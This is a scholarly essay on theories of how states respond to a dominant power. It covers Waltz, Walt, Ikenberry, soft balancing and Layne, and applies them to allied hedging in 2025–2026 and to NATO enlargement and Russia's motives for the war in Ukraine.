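Pomeroy's theory helps Waltz's argument by offering a reason why different leaders of a dominant state might behave alike, but it contradicts his account of how the danger arises. Waltz wrote in 1979 that "the more powerful enjoy wider margins of safety", and he thought this safety left them free to act on impulse. In his account, a dominant state attacks a weak country because little can go wrong. Pomeroy argues that power makes leaders feel less safe, so they attack because they think the weak country is dangerous.

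A third possibility, between these two, is that Americans notice threats more readily because they can imagine doing something about them, as the foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan suggested in 2002. People who can act on a threat have reason to watch for it, and need not be irrational or especially afraid. This fits Pomeroy's experiments fairly well, since he gave the strong country a promising way to deal with the problem.

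All of these accounts predict that a dominant state will intervene often, so its leaders' actions cannot easily show which account is right. Their private beliefs are better evidence. Friedman, in the Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation, treats alarm as a way to win public support for policies that power has made possible. If he is right, officials should be more alarmed in public than in secret, whereas if Pomeroy is right, their secret assessments should be just as alarmed. Pomeroy's documents stop in 1988, before American power became unbalanced, so the most useful test would apply his question to records from the 1990s as the government releases them. Powell's complaint in 1991 that he was "running out of demons" suggests that at least one senior official felt safer as American power grew.

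Pomeroy also has difficulty explaining the American reaction to the attacks of September 2001. The United States was as powerful in August as in October, so power cannot explain why its leaders suddenly became afraid. He suggests that a sense of power may have made them overreact, and a comparison with weaker states that suffered terrorist attacks might test this. Spain treated the Madrid bombings of 2004, which killed about 190 people, mainly as a matter for the police. But Spain could not have invaded Iraq on its own, so the comparison cannot show whether its government was calmer or just had fewer options.

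The accounts differ most clearly about what happens when a dominant state loses its lead. Waltz would expect its leaders to become more afraid and more careful, while Pomeroy would expect them to become less afraid. Pomeroy warns that adding to American power over China is likely to make Americans see China as a greater threat, and he suggests that rising states may feel more fear than declining ones. The German government of 1914 is hard to fit with his view, because it was afraid of falling behind Russia. American alarm about China has also grown as the American lead has shrunk. To explain this, Pomeroy would need to show that the officials most confident of American strength are also the most worried about China, as he found among Russians who thought their country was rising.

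## Whether states fear power or hostile intentions

Waltz's warning depends on his claim that weaker states fear the strongest state because nobody can guarantee how it will behave later. Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, from the 1980s, keeps much of this reasoning but holds that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. If Walt is right, the dominant state's character matters a great deal, because a state that others trust could stay dominant for a long time without frightening them.

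### Four sources of threat

In his chapter for Ikenberry's collection, Walt names four things that make a state threatening. The first is its total power, meaning its population, wealth and armed strength. The second is nearness, because armies lose strength with distance, especially across water. The third is offensive capability, which includes long-range mobile forces and any ideology that could spread and destabilise other governments. The fourth is perceived intentions, because other states see little point in appeasing a known aggressor and so look for allies against it. An increase in any of the four makes balancing more likely if the others stay the same.

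Walt admits that nobody has found a valid way to add the four sources of threat together. This may make his theory too flexible. If a country sides with the stronger of two powers, a defender of the theory can usually find that the weaker one was closer or more hostile. A convincing test needs a case in which one source of threat changed while the others did not.

### The Cold War and Cuba

The Cold War is Walt's best-known example. In 1948 the American diplomat George Kennan estimated that the United States had about half of the world's wealth but only 6.3 percent of its people. It was also the only country with atomic bombs until 1949. Waltz expected states to join the weaker side when they can choose, but Western Europe and Japan allied with the stronger side for forty years. Walt argues that they did so because the United States was mainly just powerful, while the Soviet Union was also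 close, well armed for attack and apparently hostile.

Waltz could reply that his theory concerns the great powers, and that the two superpowers did balance each other. This is a fair defence, but his theory still does not explain which side the allies chose.

The case is weaker evidence about intentions than it first appears. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany, and the United States was an ocean away. A West German who thought both governments equally aggressive would still have had good reason to prefer the distant one. Layne also observes that just after the war, West European leaders worried more about communist parties at home than about the Soviet Union, and sided with Washington partly to get economic aid.

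Cuba comes closer to a good test of Walt's theory. The United States was about as strong in 1961 as in 1958, and just as close to Cuba. But in 1959 Fidel Castro overthrew a government friendly to Washington, and in April 1961 the United States sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles. Cuba became a Soviet ally. American hostility can explain this change in a way that American power and proximity cannot. However, Castro's own beliefs might have led him to ally with Moscow anyway, and he could not have defied Washington for long without Soviet help.

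### Why no coalition formed in the 1990s

After 1991 the Soviet threat no longer kept American allies loyal, and Waltz's theory implied they would drift away or combine against the United States. There were some signs of this. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in July 2001, and the European Union planned a force of 60,000 troops that could act without NATO. But Walt found these efforts "half-hearted and ineffective". No major ally left. The open enemies of the United States were Cuba, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and North Korea, whose combined economies were about 2 percent the size of the American economy.

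Walt gave much of the credit to geography. The great powers of Europe and Asia are neighbours, so they worry more about one another than about a country across the ocean. A European diplomat explained, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." The United States also was not trying to take anyone's territory. Walt did not think this good reputation was permanent. He advised Washington not to use large-scale force unless at least one other major power joined in, and he thought Britain alone would not normally be enough.

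Walt also recommended that the United States show good intentions through actions a hostile state would be unwilling to take, since any state can promise to behave well. His example was the Clinton administration's decision to stop opposing a German candidate for head of the International Monetary Fund. The example is weak, because a government that planned to dominate Europe could have made the same concession. Giving up a military capability would reveal far more, but Walt also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

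Ikenberry emphasises institutions. After 1945, he argues, weaker states feared that the United States would either dominate them or abandon them. It eased both fears by binding itself to alliances and rules that gave them a say, and in return they accepted its leadership. He compares these institutions to a constitution, which stops the winner of an election from destroying the loser. International rules similarly limit what a state can do with an advantage, so others have less reason to fear that advantage. American democracy also helps, because an open press and a divided government let foreigners anticipate policy and lobby to change it.

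A strong state has two reasons to accept such limits. Rules can preserve arrangements it likes after its lead has shrunk, and willing followers are easier to manage than coerced ones. Ikenberry acknowledges that the first reason disappears for a state that expects to stay far ahead. The second weakens if coercion becomes easy. A dominant state is therefore least likely to bind itself when its lead is largest and most secure, which is when other states would most want it restrained.

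Walt doubted that these institutions could restrain the United States without a common enemy. The United States chose not to work through NATO when it went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, and an American official explained that the fewer people it relied on, the fewer permissions it needed. Layne thinks the rules never restrained Washington much. In 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted to consult the Europeans "without limiting U.S. freedom of action unduly". Layne also lists the Suez, Berlin and Cuban missile crises and the Vietnam War as cases of the United States acting alone. Suez is an odd choice, because most of the United Nations supported Washington against Britain and France in 1956.

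John Owen, another contributor to the collection, thinks China had been slowly building up its forces to balance American power since the early 1990s and that Russia wavered, while Japan and Western Europe did not balance at all. He attributes the difference to leaders' beliefs. Liberal leaders see American gains as gains for their own cause. Communists, ultranationalists and theocrats believe, correctly in his view, that the United States would like to see their systems replaced. Washington then treats liberal governments better, which confirms both groups' beliefs.

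Owen's best evidence comes from inside single countries. After Mussolini fell in 1943, Italian communists and socialists feared the United States and welcomed growing Soviet power, while Christian Democrats and liberals felt the reverse, even though they all lived at the same distance from the same two powers. But ideology cannot explain everything. Owen notes that Russia and apparently China stopped balancing, at least temporarily, after the attacks of September 2001, although neither had become more liberal. A democratic China might also have resented American support for Taiwan.

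William Wohlforth's explanation does not depend on other states trusting the United States. He argues that the American lead was so large that no state could expect to win a war or a long rivalry, and that none wanted to attract the "focused enmity" of the United States by trying. A state that began to arm would also have alarmed its neighbours before it could rival American power. Japan, for example, could hardly have matched American forces without frightening China.

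The size of the lead depends on the measure. By Owen's figures for 1999, the United States produced 23 percent of the world's output, while the European Union, China and Japan together produced 39 percent. They had the economic means to eventually form a counterweight. Timing was a harder problem, because a coalition takes years to build and its first members would have been vulnerable in the meantime.

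Waltz argued that Washington had suppressed balancing in Europe. In 1991 a senior State Department official, Reginald Bartholomew, sent European members of NATO a letter warning them against forming independent positions on defence. France and Germany had hoped to develop a European defence policy outside American control, but the administration quickly blocked the idea. Layne describes similar pressure before and after. In 1963 the Kennedy administration made West Germany choose between France and the United States, which ruined a French plan for an independent European defence. In 2000 Defense Secretary William Cohen warned that a separate European force would make NATO a "relic of the past".

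These episodes show that Washington wanted to keep its allies dependent. They are weaker evidence that the allies would otherwise have balanced against the United States, since the allies might have armed against Russia or one another. American pressure also worked mainly because European governments valued American protection, so Waltz's explanation relies partly on the trust that Walt describes.

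| | Why others did not balance | What would make them start | Does the dominant state's character matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walt | It was far away and seemed unaggressive | Aggressive conduct or new offensive forces | Yes, but good conduct can lapse |
| Ikenberry | Rules and open politics limited it | A leader that ignores the rules | Yes, especially its institutions |
| Owen | Liberal leaders abroad shared its values | A change of ideology on either side | Yes, but differently for each observer |
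| Wohlforth | Its lead was too large | A smaller lead | Not much |
| Waltz | It suppressed balancing in Europe, and new powers take time to rise | New great powers | No |

If Owen is right that the same United States can reassure Tokyo and threaten Beijing, neither side of the argument can call it simply "benign" or "dangerous", because the description depends on which government is judging. Wohlforth's answer leaves open whether other governments trusted the United States at all.

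### Soft balancing and its critics

Some scholars thought that states had begun to balance against the United States in a milder form. Paul (2005) argued that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had mostly given up countering it with arms and alliances. They did not fear for their survival, because the United States preferred indirect influence to conquest and several of them had nuclear weapons. But they disliked its growing readiness to attack other countries, so they formed limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, and hinted that they might go further. Paul called this soft balancing. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, also included economic measures and warned that soft balancing could lead to military balancing if the United States continued its aggressive unilateral policies.

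Soft balancing did not stop either of the wars that Paul examines, Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. Russia and China were ready to veto any resolution authorising force over Kosovo, so NATO began bombing Serbia without one. Russia then proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, but it lost by twelve votes to three.

Weak states used similar methods long before the Cold War ended. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long 2015) describes how Latin American governments tried to end American military interventions between 1898 and 1936 by establishing international norms against them. In 1936 the United States formally accepted the principle of non-intervention without reservations, though it also had its own reasons, since its occupations in the Caribbean were expensive and unpopular. The norm made open invasion more embarrassing, but it did not stop the United States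 from secretly organising the overthrow of Guatemala's government in 1954.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, object that the term "soft balancing" makes ordinary disputes seem more important than they are. France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold in the 1960s, and European allies refused to help in Vietnam, yet nobody thought they had become rivals of the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that an action counts as balancing only if it is a response to the concentration of American power and the state would not otherwise take it. They offer four ordinary explanations to rule out first: economic interest, regional security, disagreement over a particular policy and domestic politics.

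They apply this test to the cases that supporters of the idea cite most often: Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, European defence cooperation, and opposition to the Iraq war. They find no evidence that American power, or fear of it, influenced any of them. In Iran's case, for example, Russia's nuclear industry was short of money in the 1990s, and its contract to build a reactor at Bushehr was worth about $800 million.

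Brooks and Wohlforth's test is harder to apply to Iraq. France may have objected to the invasion simply because it thought it was unwise. But only a very powerful state could have carried out such a war over the objections of other great powers, so the disagreement was partly about what American power allowed. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that France would have opposed the same war by any state, but this is hard to check because no other state could have fought it.

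In *Waiting for Balancing*, Lieber and Alexander (2005) also deny that states were balancing against the United States. They argue that American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, and that most other countries either shared its aims or had no direct stake. Their argument is close to Walt's theory and predicts that only the targets will resist. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, fits that prediction.

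Public statements are poor evidence of whether states fear power or hostile intentions. French, Russian and Chinese presidents all said they wanted a world with several centres of power, but such language can easily make a policy sound principled. Nexon (2009), in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, reviewed four books on the subject and recommended studying how balance-of-power language is used to justify policy. He concluded that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, and that a weaker version is defensible only if it separates the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about their results.

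### Layne's case against benevolent hegemony

Layne thought the critics were looking for the wrong kind of balancing. In his 2006 article he described "leash-slipping", in which a state that does not expect the dominant state to attack it still builds up its own forces so it can act without the dominant state's permission. It does this to protect itself in case the dominant state becomes less friendly.

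He gives three examples. Between 1945 and 1948 Britain hoped to lead a "third force" equal to the United States and the Soviet Union. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, later said of the decision to build a British atomic bomb, "We couldn't allow ourselves to be wholly in their hands," meaning the Americans'. In the 1960s President Charles de Gaulle developed French nuclear weapons and tried to organise European defence around France and West Germany. The third example is the European Union's defence plans after 1999.

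The British and French cases weaken the idea that governments fear only hostile intentions, because both governments worried about depending on a friendly state. But the Soviet Union also threatened Europe at the time, and a British or French bomb was useful against Moscow too. Britain's project failed for lack of resources, and the European Union's force stayed small. The definition is also so broad that almost any ally that modernises its army could qualify, so only evidence about motives, like Attlee's remark, can show that a government was arming to be free of the United States.

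Layne's criticism of balance-of-threat theory is stronger. He points out that total power, nearness and offensive capability all correlate closely with military power, which leaves intentions as the only clear difference between Walt's theory and Waltz's. Intentions are hard to read and can change. A government that misjudges one of several great powers can find allies among the rest, but nobody can correct the mistake when there is only one great power. Other states should therefore judge a dominant state by its capabilities, and the dominant state has the burden of proving it is harmless.

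He doubts that the United States could meet this burden. It had troops in Europe and the Persian Gulf and strong forces in East Asia, so it was not a distant island. He also doesn't think that democracy made it safe, since democracies have threatened one another when important interests were at stake. He cites a 2006 poll in which Europeans considered the United States a greater threat to international stability than China or Iran. But that poll came three years after the invasion of Iraq, so it may reflect American actions more than American power.

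This argument is a good reason for caution and the best support for Waltz's claim in this debate. It is less accurate about how governments behave, because European governments would hardly have cut their armies in the 1990s if they had thought that misjudging Washington could be ruinous.

### American allies in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term came close to a natural test of whether states respond to power or to intentions. American power changed little between 2024 and 2025, but allies soon had new information about American intentions. Trump said that allies who "don't pay" would not be defended, and he spoke of annexing Canada and Greenland. Walt's theory predicts that allies would respond, while a theory based only on power predicts little change in their behavior.

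Allies did respond, mostly by hedging, which means preparing alternatives to an alliance without leaving it. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, who was about to become German chancellor, said that Europe should gradually become independent of the United States, and the next month Germany relaxed its constitutional borrowing limit to pay for defence. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit thousands of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in return for better access for its farm exports. Gvalia and Lebanidze argue that American pressure and the threats to Greenland encouraged "measurable" hedging towards China. They also think that Gulf states began hedging after Iran attacked them for helping the United States in the 2026 war. Gvalia and Lebanidze offer no measurements, so the extent of this hedging is uncertain.

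The motive also matters, because an ally may fear either that the United States will coerce it or that the United States will leave. John Mearsheimer argued in 2001, as Brooks and Wohlforth recall, that allies were becoming more independent because they thought the United States might be unreliable in a crisis. Acting on that fear is nearly the opposite of balancing against American power. Most European rearmament fits his explanation, since its declared purpose was to deter Russia. European governments were also partly doing what Washington asked, since Trump had demanded that they rearm. In June 2025, NATO members promised to raise their spending on defence and related needs to 5 percent of national income by 2035.

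Greenland is better evidence of fear of the United States itself. In January 2026 several European allies sent small groups of soldiers there, officially to prepare for a Danish-led exercise. They could not have stopped an American landing, but they would have made one politically riskier. Even then, Denmark stayed in NATO and negotiated. Canada's agreement with China concerned trade, and Canada kept its air defences under a joint command with the United States. The allies seem to have changed their policies because they thought American intentions had changed, and to have kept those changes modest because they still depended on American power.

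Waltz's supporters can also cite this evidence. For decades European governments had good reason to think the United States was friendly, and they relied on it for intelligence, air defence and nuclear deterrence. Trump made them doubt that friendship within a few weeks, but they will need many years to build replacements. A government that waits for signs of hostile intentions before worrying about power may start preparing too late.

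## NATO enlargement and Russian fears

The European allies that Trump alarmed in 2025 had trusted American protection for decades, but Russia had not. From 1990 onwards American leaders told leaders in Moscow that NATO, which the West had built against the Soviet Union, was no threat to them, while the alliance grew from 16 members to 32. Its enlargement is therefore a good test of whether a dominant state can reassure a weaker one by declaring good intentions.

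### From German unity to the war in Ukraine

In 1990 the Soviet Union agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, several of its former allies asked to join. President Clinton first offered them the Partnership for Peace, a looser arrangement that was also open to Russia. When his secretary of state described it to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, in October 1993, Yeltsin understood that NATO would offer it instead of admitting new members. War on the Rocks' *Promises Made, Promises Broken* examines this episode. By late 1994 Clinton was moving towards enlargement, and at a summit in Budapest that December Yeltsin warned of a "cold peace". The National Security Archive (2021), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes the outburst partly to Clinton's attempt to expand NATO and be Russia's partner at the same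 time.

In March 1997 Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki. According to a State Department cable, the Russians wanted to exclude former Soviet republics from NATO and Clinton refused. Yeltsin said he would sign an agreement with the alliance anyway, "not because I want to but because it is a forced step", according to IntelliNews' *Clinton promised Yeltsin Nato expansion "no threat", newly declassified documents show*. The agreement, the Founding Act of May 1997, created a joint council. In it NATO also said that it had no plans to put nuclear weapons in new member states and, in the conditions of the time, no need to keep large combat forces there permanently. The two sides disagreed about what this reassurance meant even before they signed the act. Yeltsin suggested that the commitments were binding and that the council would decide by consensus. Clinton replied that Russia had "a voice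 but not a veto", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and West Clash over NATO Agreement*.

The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined NATO in March 1999. Twelve days later the alliance began bombing Serbia over Kosovo, which made it harder to call NATO purely defensive. Seven more countries joined in 2004, among them Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union. At Bucharest in April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would become members, but France and Germany resisted giving them a formal path to membership. Russia thus had warning of a future loss, and the two countries had no NATO protection in the meantime. That August Russia fought a short war with Georgia. In 2014, after protests had driven out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine.

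In December 2021, with a large army near Ukraine's border, Russia published two draft treaties that would have ended NATO's enlargement and moved the alliance's forces back to where they had been in May 1997. The United States refused to rule out Ukrainian membership but offered talks about missiles and exercises. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, then ended decades of military non-alignment by joining NATO in April 2023, and Sweden joined in March 2024.

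### What Western leaders said in 1990

On 9 February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that if a united Germany stayed in NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction and forces would not move "one inch to the east". Russian leaders later called this a promise that the West had broken. The treaty on Germany signed that September restricts which troops may serve in former East Germany, but contains nothing about other countries.

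In *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), the historian Mark Kramer argues that Baker and Gorbachev were discussing only East Germany. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still existed, and Poland's prime minister was so worried about a united Germany that he wanted Soviet troops to stay. Two weeks before he met Baker, Gorbachev had told his advisers that they could delay German unity for several years. Kramer reasons that Gorbachev expected to keep the Warsaw Pact, so he would not have thought to ask whether its members might join NATO.

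The National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017) records that on 6 February 1990 Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, told his British counterpart that the Russians needed some assurance that if Poland left the Warsaw Pact one day, it "would not join NATO the next". Genscher's remark to another Western minister was not itself a promise to Moscow. But in March 1991 the Soviet defence minister asked the British prime minister, John Major, about East European interest in NATO, and Major answered, "Nothing of the sort will happen." Major said this after the treaty on Germany, so it cannot have secured Soviet consent to German unity, but it was still an assurance about Eastern Europe.

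Joshua Shifrinson's *Deal or No Deal* (2016) goes further than most accounts. It argues that American officials gave the Soviets informal assurances through most of 1990, and that enlargement violated the "spirit" of those talks even though no formal deal existed. It also argues that Washington misled Moscow by describing a shared European order while working for one that the United States would dominate. But in October 1990 American officials were still divided. The Defense Department wanted to leave "the door ajar" for East European members, while the State Department opposed forming an anti-Soviet coalition up to the Soviet border, and President Bush sided with the State Department. That looks more like indecision than deception, though a divided government can also mislead people.

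Mary Sarotte, who wrote the enlargement history *Not One Inch*, takes a middle position. She thinks the February talks touched on more than East Germany, but she and Kramer agree in an exchange of letters that no formal pledge emerged. She calls Vladimir Putin's version of events a "betrayal myth". Trachtenberg (2020), in *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, finds the Russian allegations "by no means baseless". Gorbachev's own testimony does not settle the question, because he once complained that the Americans had broken an assurance but said in 2014 that nobody had raised the subject, as Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS) points out in *“Breach of Promise” by the West*.

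The dispute between Shifrinson and Kramer matters less to the question of reassurance than its heat suggests. If Shifrinson is right, the Bush administration gave assurances to the Soviet Union, which had ceased to exist by 1992, and the Clinton administration did not feel bound by them. If Kramer is right, Moscow had only a friendly tone to rely on. Both accounts support Waltz's claim that no government can guarantee its successors' restraint.

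In *NATO Non-expansion and German Reunification* (Maass and Shifrinson 2017), Richard Maass objects that Shifrinson mixes the historical question of what American leaders offered with causal and moral questions. An assurance could have been real and still have had little to do with a war three decades later. If enlargement did help to cause that war, Putin would still be responsible for ordering it.

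### The warnings of Waltz and Kennan

Waltz called the reasons for enlargement weak and the reasons against it strong. He thought it would draw new lines of division in Europe, weaken the Russians most inclined towards liberal democracy, make further nuclear cuts less likely and push Russia towards China. (Russia did later draw closer to China.) He also thought Russians had good reason to expect that former Soviet republics would be next. NATO had held naval exercises with Ukraine in the Black Sea in 1997, and the following year Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, told Ukrainians to prepare to join by 2010. Waltz wanted economic help for Eastern Europe instead, because he believed that the new members' military security was not in danger, though few people in Warsaw or Tallinn would have agreed.

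George Kennan, who had devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, called enlargement "the most fateful error of American policy in the entire post-cold-war era". Kennan (1997), in *A Fateful Error*, predicted that it would inflame Russian nationalism, harm Russian democracy and bring back the atmosphere of the Cold War. He wrote that Russians were "little impressed with American assurances" that enlargement reflected no hostile intentions. They would have to accept it because they were weak, but they would regard it as a rebuff and look elsewhere for security. In the spring of 1998 the American Senate approved the first three new members by 80 votes to 19, as The New York Sun's *Ukraine* recalls. Kennan, by then 94, told the columnist Thomas Friedman (1998), in *Now a Word From X*, that it was "the beginning of a new cold war" and that the Russians would gradually react badly.

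Much of what Kennan predicted happened. His most specific fear did not quite come true, because the Russian parliament ratified the START II nuclear treaty in 2000, after the first new members had joined NATO, though the treaty never took effect. It is harder to know how much enlargement contributed, because Russians also lived through an economic collapse, two wars in Chechnya and the rise of a president who dismantled their democracy. Goldgeier and Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, argue that any verdict on enlargement depends on a judgement about what would have happened if NATO had not grown. Kennan's forecast was good, but that does not show that his explanation was right.

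Waltz's warning is also hard to reconcile with his own views. He believed that nuclear weapons protect the states that have them from conquest, and Russia had thousands. By that reasoning, Polish membership could not endanger Russia's survival. It could reduce Russia's influence over its neighbours and its standing in the world, and Kennan named prestige before security when he described what Russians would feel they had lost. A government that resents such losses may need different reassurance from one that fears attack. A promise to respect Russia's territory would not have restored its influence in Warsaw.

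### Kydd's model of trust

In *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2001) tries to explain how enlargement could build trust with some states and destroy it with others. He starts from the conditions that NATO set for new members, which had to be democratic, keep their armed forces under civilian control and settle disputes with their neighbours. Suppose that membership is worth *B* to a candidate, and that meeting the conditions costs a cooperative government *c* and an uncooperative one *C*. If *B* is greater than *c* but less than *C*, only cooperative governments will comply. Compliance is then a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with bad intentions would find it too costly.

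Events in the 1990s fit this part of the model well. In 1996 Hungary and Romania, which both hoped to join NATO, signed a treaty confirming their border and the rights of minorities. Slovakia missed the first round because Western governments thought its prime minister, Vladimir Mečiar, was undemocratic. It joined in 2004, after voters had replaced him. The membership conditions reassured both existing members and newcomers about the other countries joining.

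Russia was a different audience, and what it wanted to know was whether the United States was trying to dominate Europe. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose Russian leaders put the chance of this at 20 percent. If the United States tells them it means no harm, they should still put it at 20 percent, because a domineering government would say the same. Now suppose that a domineering United States would enlarge NATO with a probability of 90 percent and a well-meaning one with a probability of 30 percent. Once enlargement happens, the chance that the United States is domineering becomes

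(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

If there was an 80 percent chance that a well-meaning United States would have enlarged NATO, the result is only 22 percent, and the Russians have learned almost nothing from the enlargement.

These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagreed. Clinton's officials thought a well-meaning alliance would naturally admit democracies that asked to join. Many Russians could see no innocent reason for extending a military alliance when nobody was threatening it, so they took enlargement as strong evidence of hostile intent, while the officials thought it was mild evidence at most. Stopping enlargement would have been a costly signal of good intentions to Moscow, but it would have left Poland and the Baltic states without the protection they wanted. This is the dilemma Kydd's subtitle refers to, and NATO could not resolve it with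 friendlier wording.

Membership for Russia itself might have done so. When an interviewer asked Putin in 2000 whether Russia could join, he said "Why not?", provided that it was an equal partner. But NATO applied its conditions to each candidate individually, and Russia wanted special standing as a great power. The conditions therefore marked Russia more clearly as an outsider, even as they made Hungary more trustworthy.

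### Why Russia's neighbours wanted to join

For Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, the unbalanced power next door was Russia. Waltz's argument about future intentions applies to Russia just as it does to the United States. In August 1993 Yeltsin said in Warsaw that Polish membership of NATO would not conflict with Russian interests, but he withdrew the remark within weeks. In December 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil, and in 2014 it broke that promise. Poles and Estonians had at least as much reason to distrust Russian declarations as Russians had to distrust American ones. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

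The eastern governments' fears also had a recent basis. In a forum on Sarotte's book (Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues 2024, in *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*), John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, faults Sarotte for neglecting what Russia was doing in neighboring countries. He writes that Moscow supported separatists in Georgia and Moldova from the moment the Soviet Union disappeared, sometimes with its own troops. This began years before anyone seriously discussed admitting particular countries to NATO, so enlargement cannot have caused it.

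Kramer, in his exchange with Sarotte, calls the eastern governments the driving force behind enlargement. Waltz thought NATO survived and grew mainly because the United States wanted it to. Each describes part of the process, since Poland could apply but the existing members had to admit it. Philip Zelikow, who handled European security on the White House staff in 1990, thinks the new commitments answered no concrete military threat at the time and were mostly gestures of solidarity. He agrees with Sarotte that Washington could have built up security partnerships slowly and put off the choice between Poland and Russia.

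Herbst thinks the 2022 invasion vindicates enlargement, because Russia attacked Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside the alliance. An opponent can reply that enlargement itself drew the line that left them outside. Herbst partly concedes this, since he thinks NATO gave too little thought to the countries it did not admit.

### Fear of NATO, fear of democracy, or a claim on the neighbours

Two days before the full-scale invasion, Person and McFaul (2022) argued in *What Putin Fears Most* that Putin feared a successful democracy in Ukraine and used NATO as an excuse. (McFaul had been the American ambassador in Moscow.) They observe that Russian complaints about NATO rose and fell, whereas alarm at a steadily growing alliance should have kept rising. Asked in 2001 about the Baltic states joining, Putin replied, "We cannot forbid people to make certain choices." In 2002 he called Ukraine's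 relations with NATO a matter for those two partners. In 2010 his successor, Dmitry Medvedev, went to a NATO summit in Lisbon and declared that the period of distance between Russia and the alliance was over.

Person and McFaul argue that Russian hostility followed not NATO enlargement but popular uprisings: Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, the Russian protests of 2011 and 2012, and Ukraine again in 2014. They add that NATO was cutting its forces in Europe while Russia was modernising its own. On this view, Putin feared Kyiv because Russians might follow its example.

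Their account leaves out some awkward facts. It moves from Georgia's revolution of 2003 to the war of 2008 without mentioning the Bucharest declaration, which came four months before the war. The good mood at Lisbon is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Ukraine had just elected Yanukovych, who abandoned its bid for membership, and Russia therefore had less to complain about. Even so, Russia's military doctrine of February 2010 listed NATO's movement towards Russia's borders among the main dangers. Putin's mildness in 2001 and 2002 is also what Kennan had expected of a weak Russia. Russian complaints may have grown because Russia became stronger, a possibility that the 2020 survey of Russian elites also raises.

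A third explanation is that Moscow wanted to control the former Soviet republics and turned against those that were moving towards NATO, the European Union or free elections. Person and McFaul partly agree, saying that Putin demanded an exclusive sphere of influence. The table compares the three explanations.

| | When Russia should turn hostile | Likely targets | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
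| Fear of NATO's power | When NATO grows or promises to grow | New or future members close to Russia | Georgia in 2008, after Bucharest | Mild reactions to the Baltic states in 2004 and Finland in 2023 |
| Fear of democracy | After democratic uprisings nearby | New democracies that Russians might copy | Ukraine in 2004 and 2014 | Mild reaction to Armenia's uprising in 2018; no new uprising in Ukraine between 2014 and the 2022 invasion |
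| Wish to control the former Soviet republics | When one is slipping away and Russia can act | Former Soviet republics, in or out of NATO | Georgia and Moldova in the early 1990s, Georgia in 2008, Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 | Acceptance of the Baltic states' membership, unless Russia was too weak to resist |

Russia's seizure of Crimea is a serious problem for an explanation based on NATO alone. A 2010 Ukrainian law that ruled out joining any military alliance was still in force, and the protests that preceded the seizure had begun over a trade and association agreement with the European Union. Putin did say afterwards that he had worried about NATO's navy using the Crimean port of Sevastopol, and he may have expected the new government to revive Ukraine's bid for membership. But the fall of a Ukrainian president he could influence was what prompted him to act.

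Armenia poses a corresponding problem for the democratic explanation. In 2018 peaceful protests there brought down a leader close to Moscow, but the new prime minister kept Armenia in Russia's military alliance, and Russia let him govern. Russia apparently would not attack a country over a democratic uprising if that country stayed on its side.

Finland is the best evidence against the view that Russia fears NATO's military power. Its border is less than 200 kilometres from St Petersburg, and its membership roughly doubled the length of NATO's land frontier with Russia. Walt thinks proximity is one of the things that make a state threatening. Yet Putin said in June 2022 that Russia did not have the kind of problem with Finland or Sweden that it had with Ukraine, though he promised to respond if NATO put forces in either country. Russia then moved many of its troops from the Finnish border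 to the war in Ukraine. This mild response may have been partly a matter of necessity, since Russia's army was too busy for a second conflict, and in 2024 Russia re-created a military district facing the region. But a government that expected NATO to attack would hardly have moved so many troops away from that border.

Neither NATO enlargement nor Ukrainian democracy by itself explains why Russia invaded in 2022. Person and McFaul point out that Ukraine's relations with NATO had not changed in the previous year. Nor had its democracy, which had elected Volodymyr Zelensky in 2019. But Western weapons and training were improving Ukraine's army, so a Russian government that meant to regain control of the country had a reason not to wait. This logic of preventive war applies whether the motive is fear or ambition. The draft treaties Russia proposed in December 2021 also suggest mixed motives.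 A government worried only about Ukrainian elections had no need to ask NATO to withdraw its forces from Poland, though it might have asked because it wanted a refusal.

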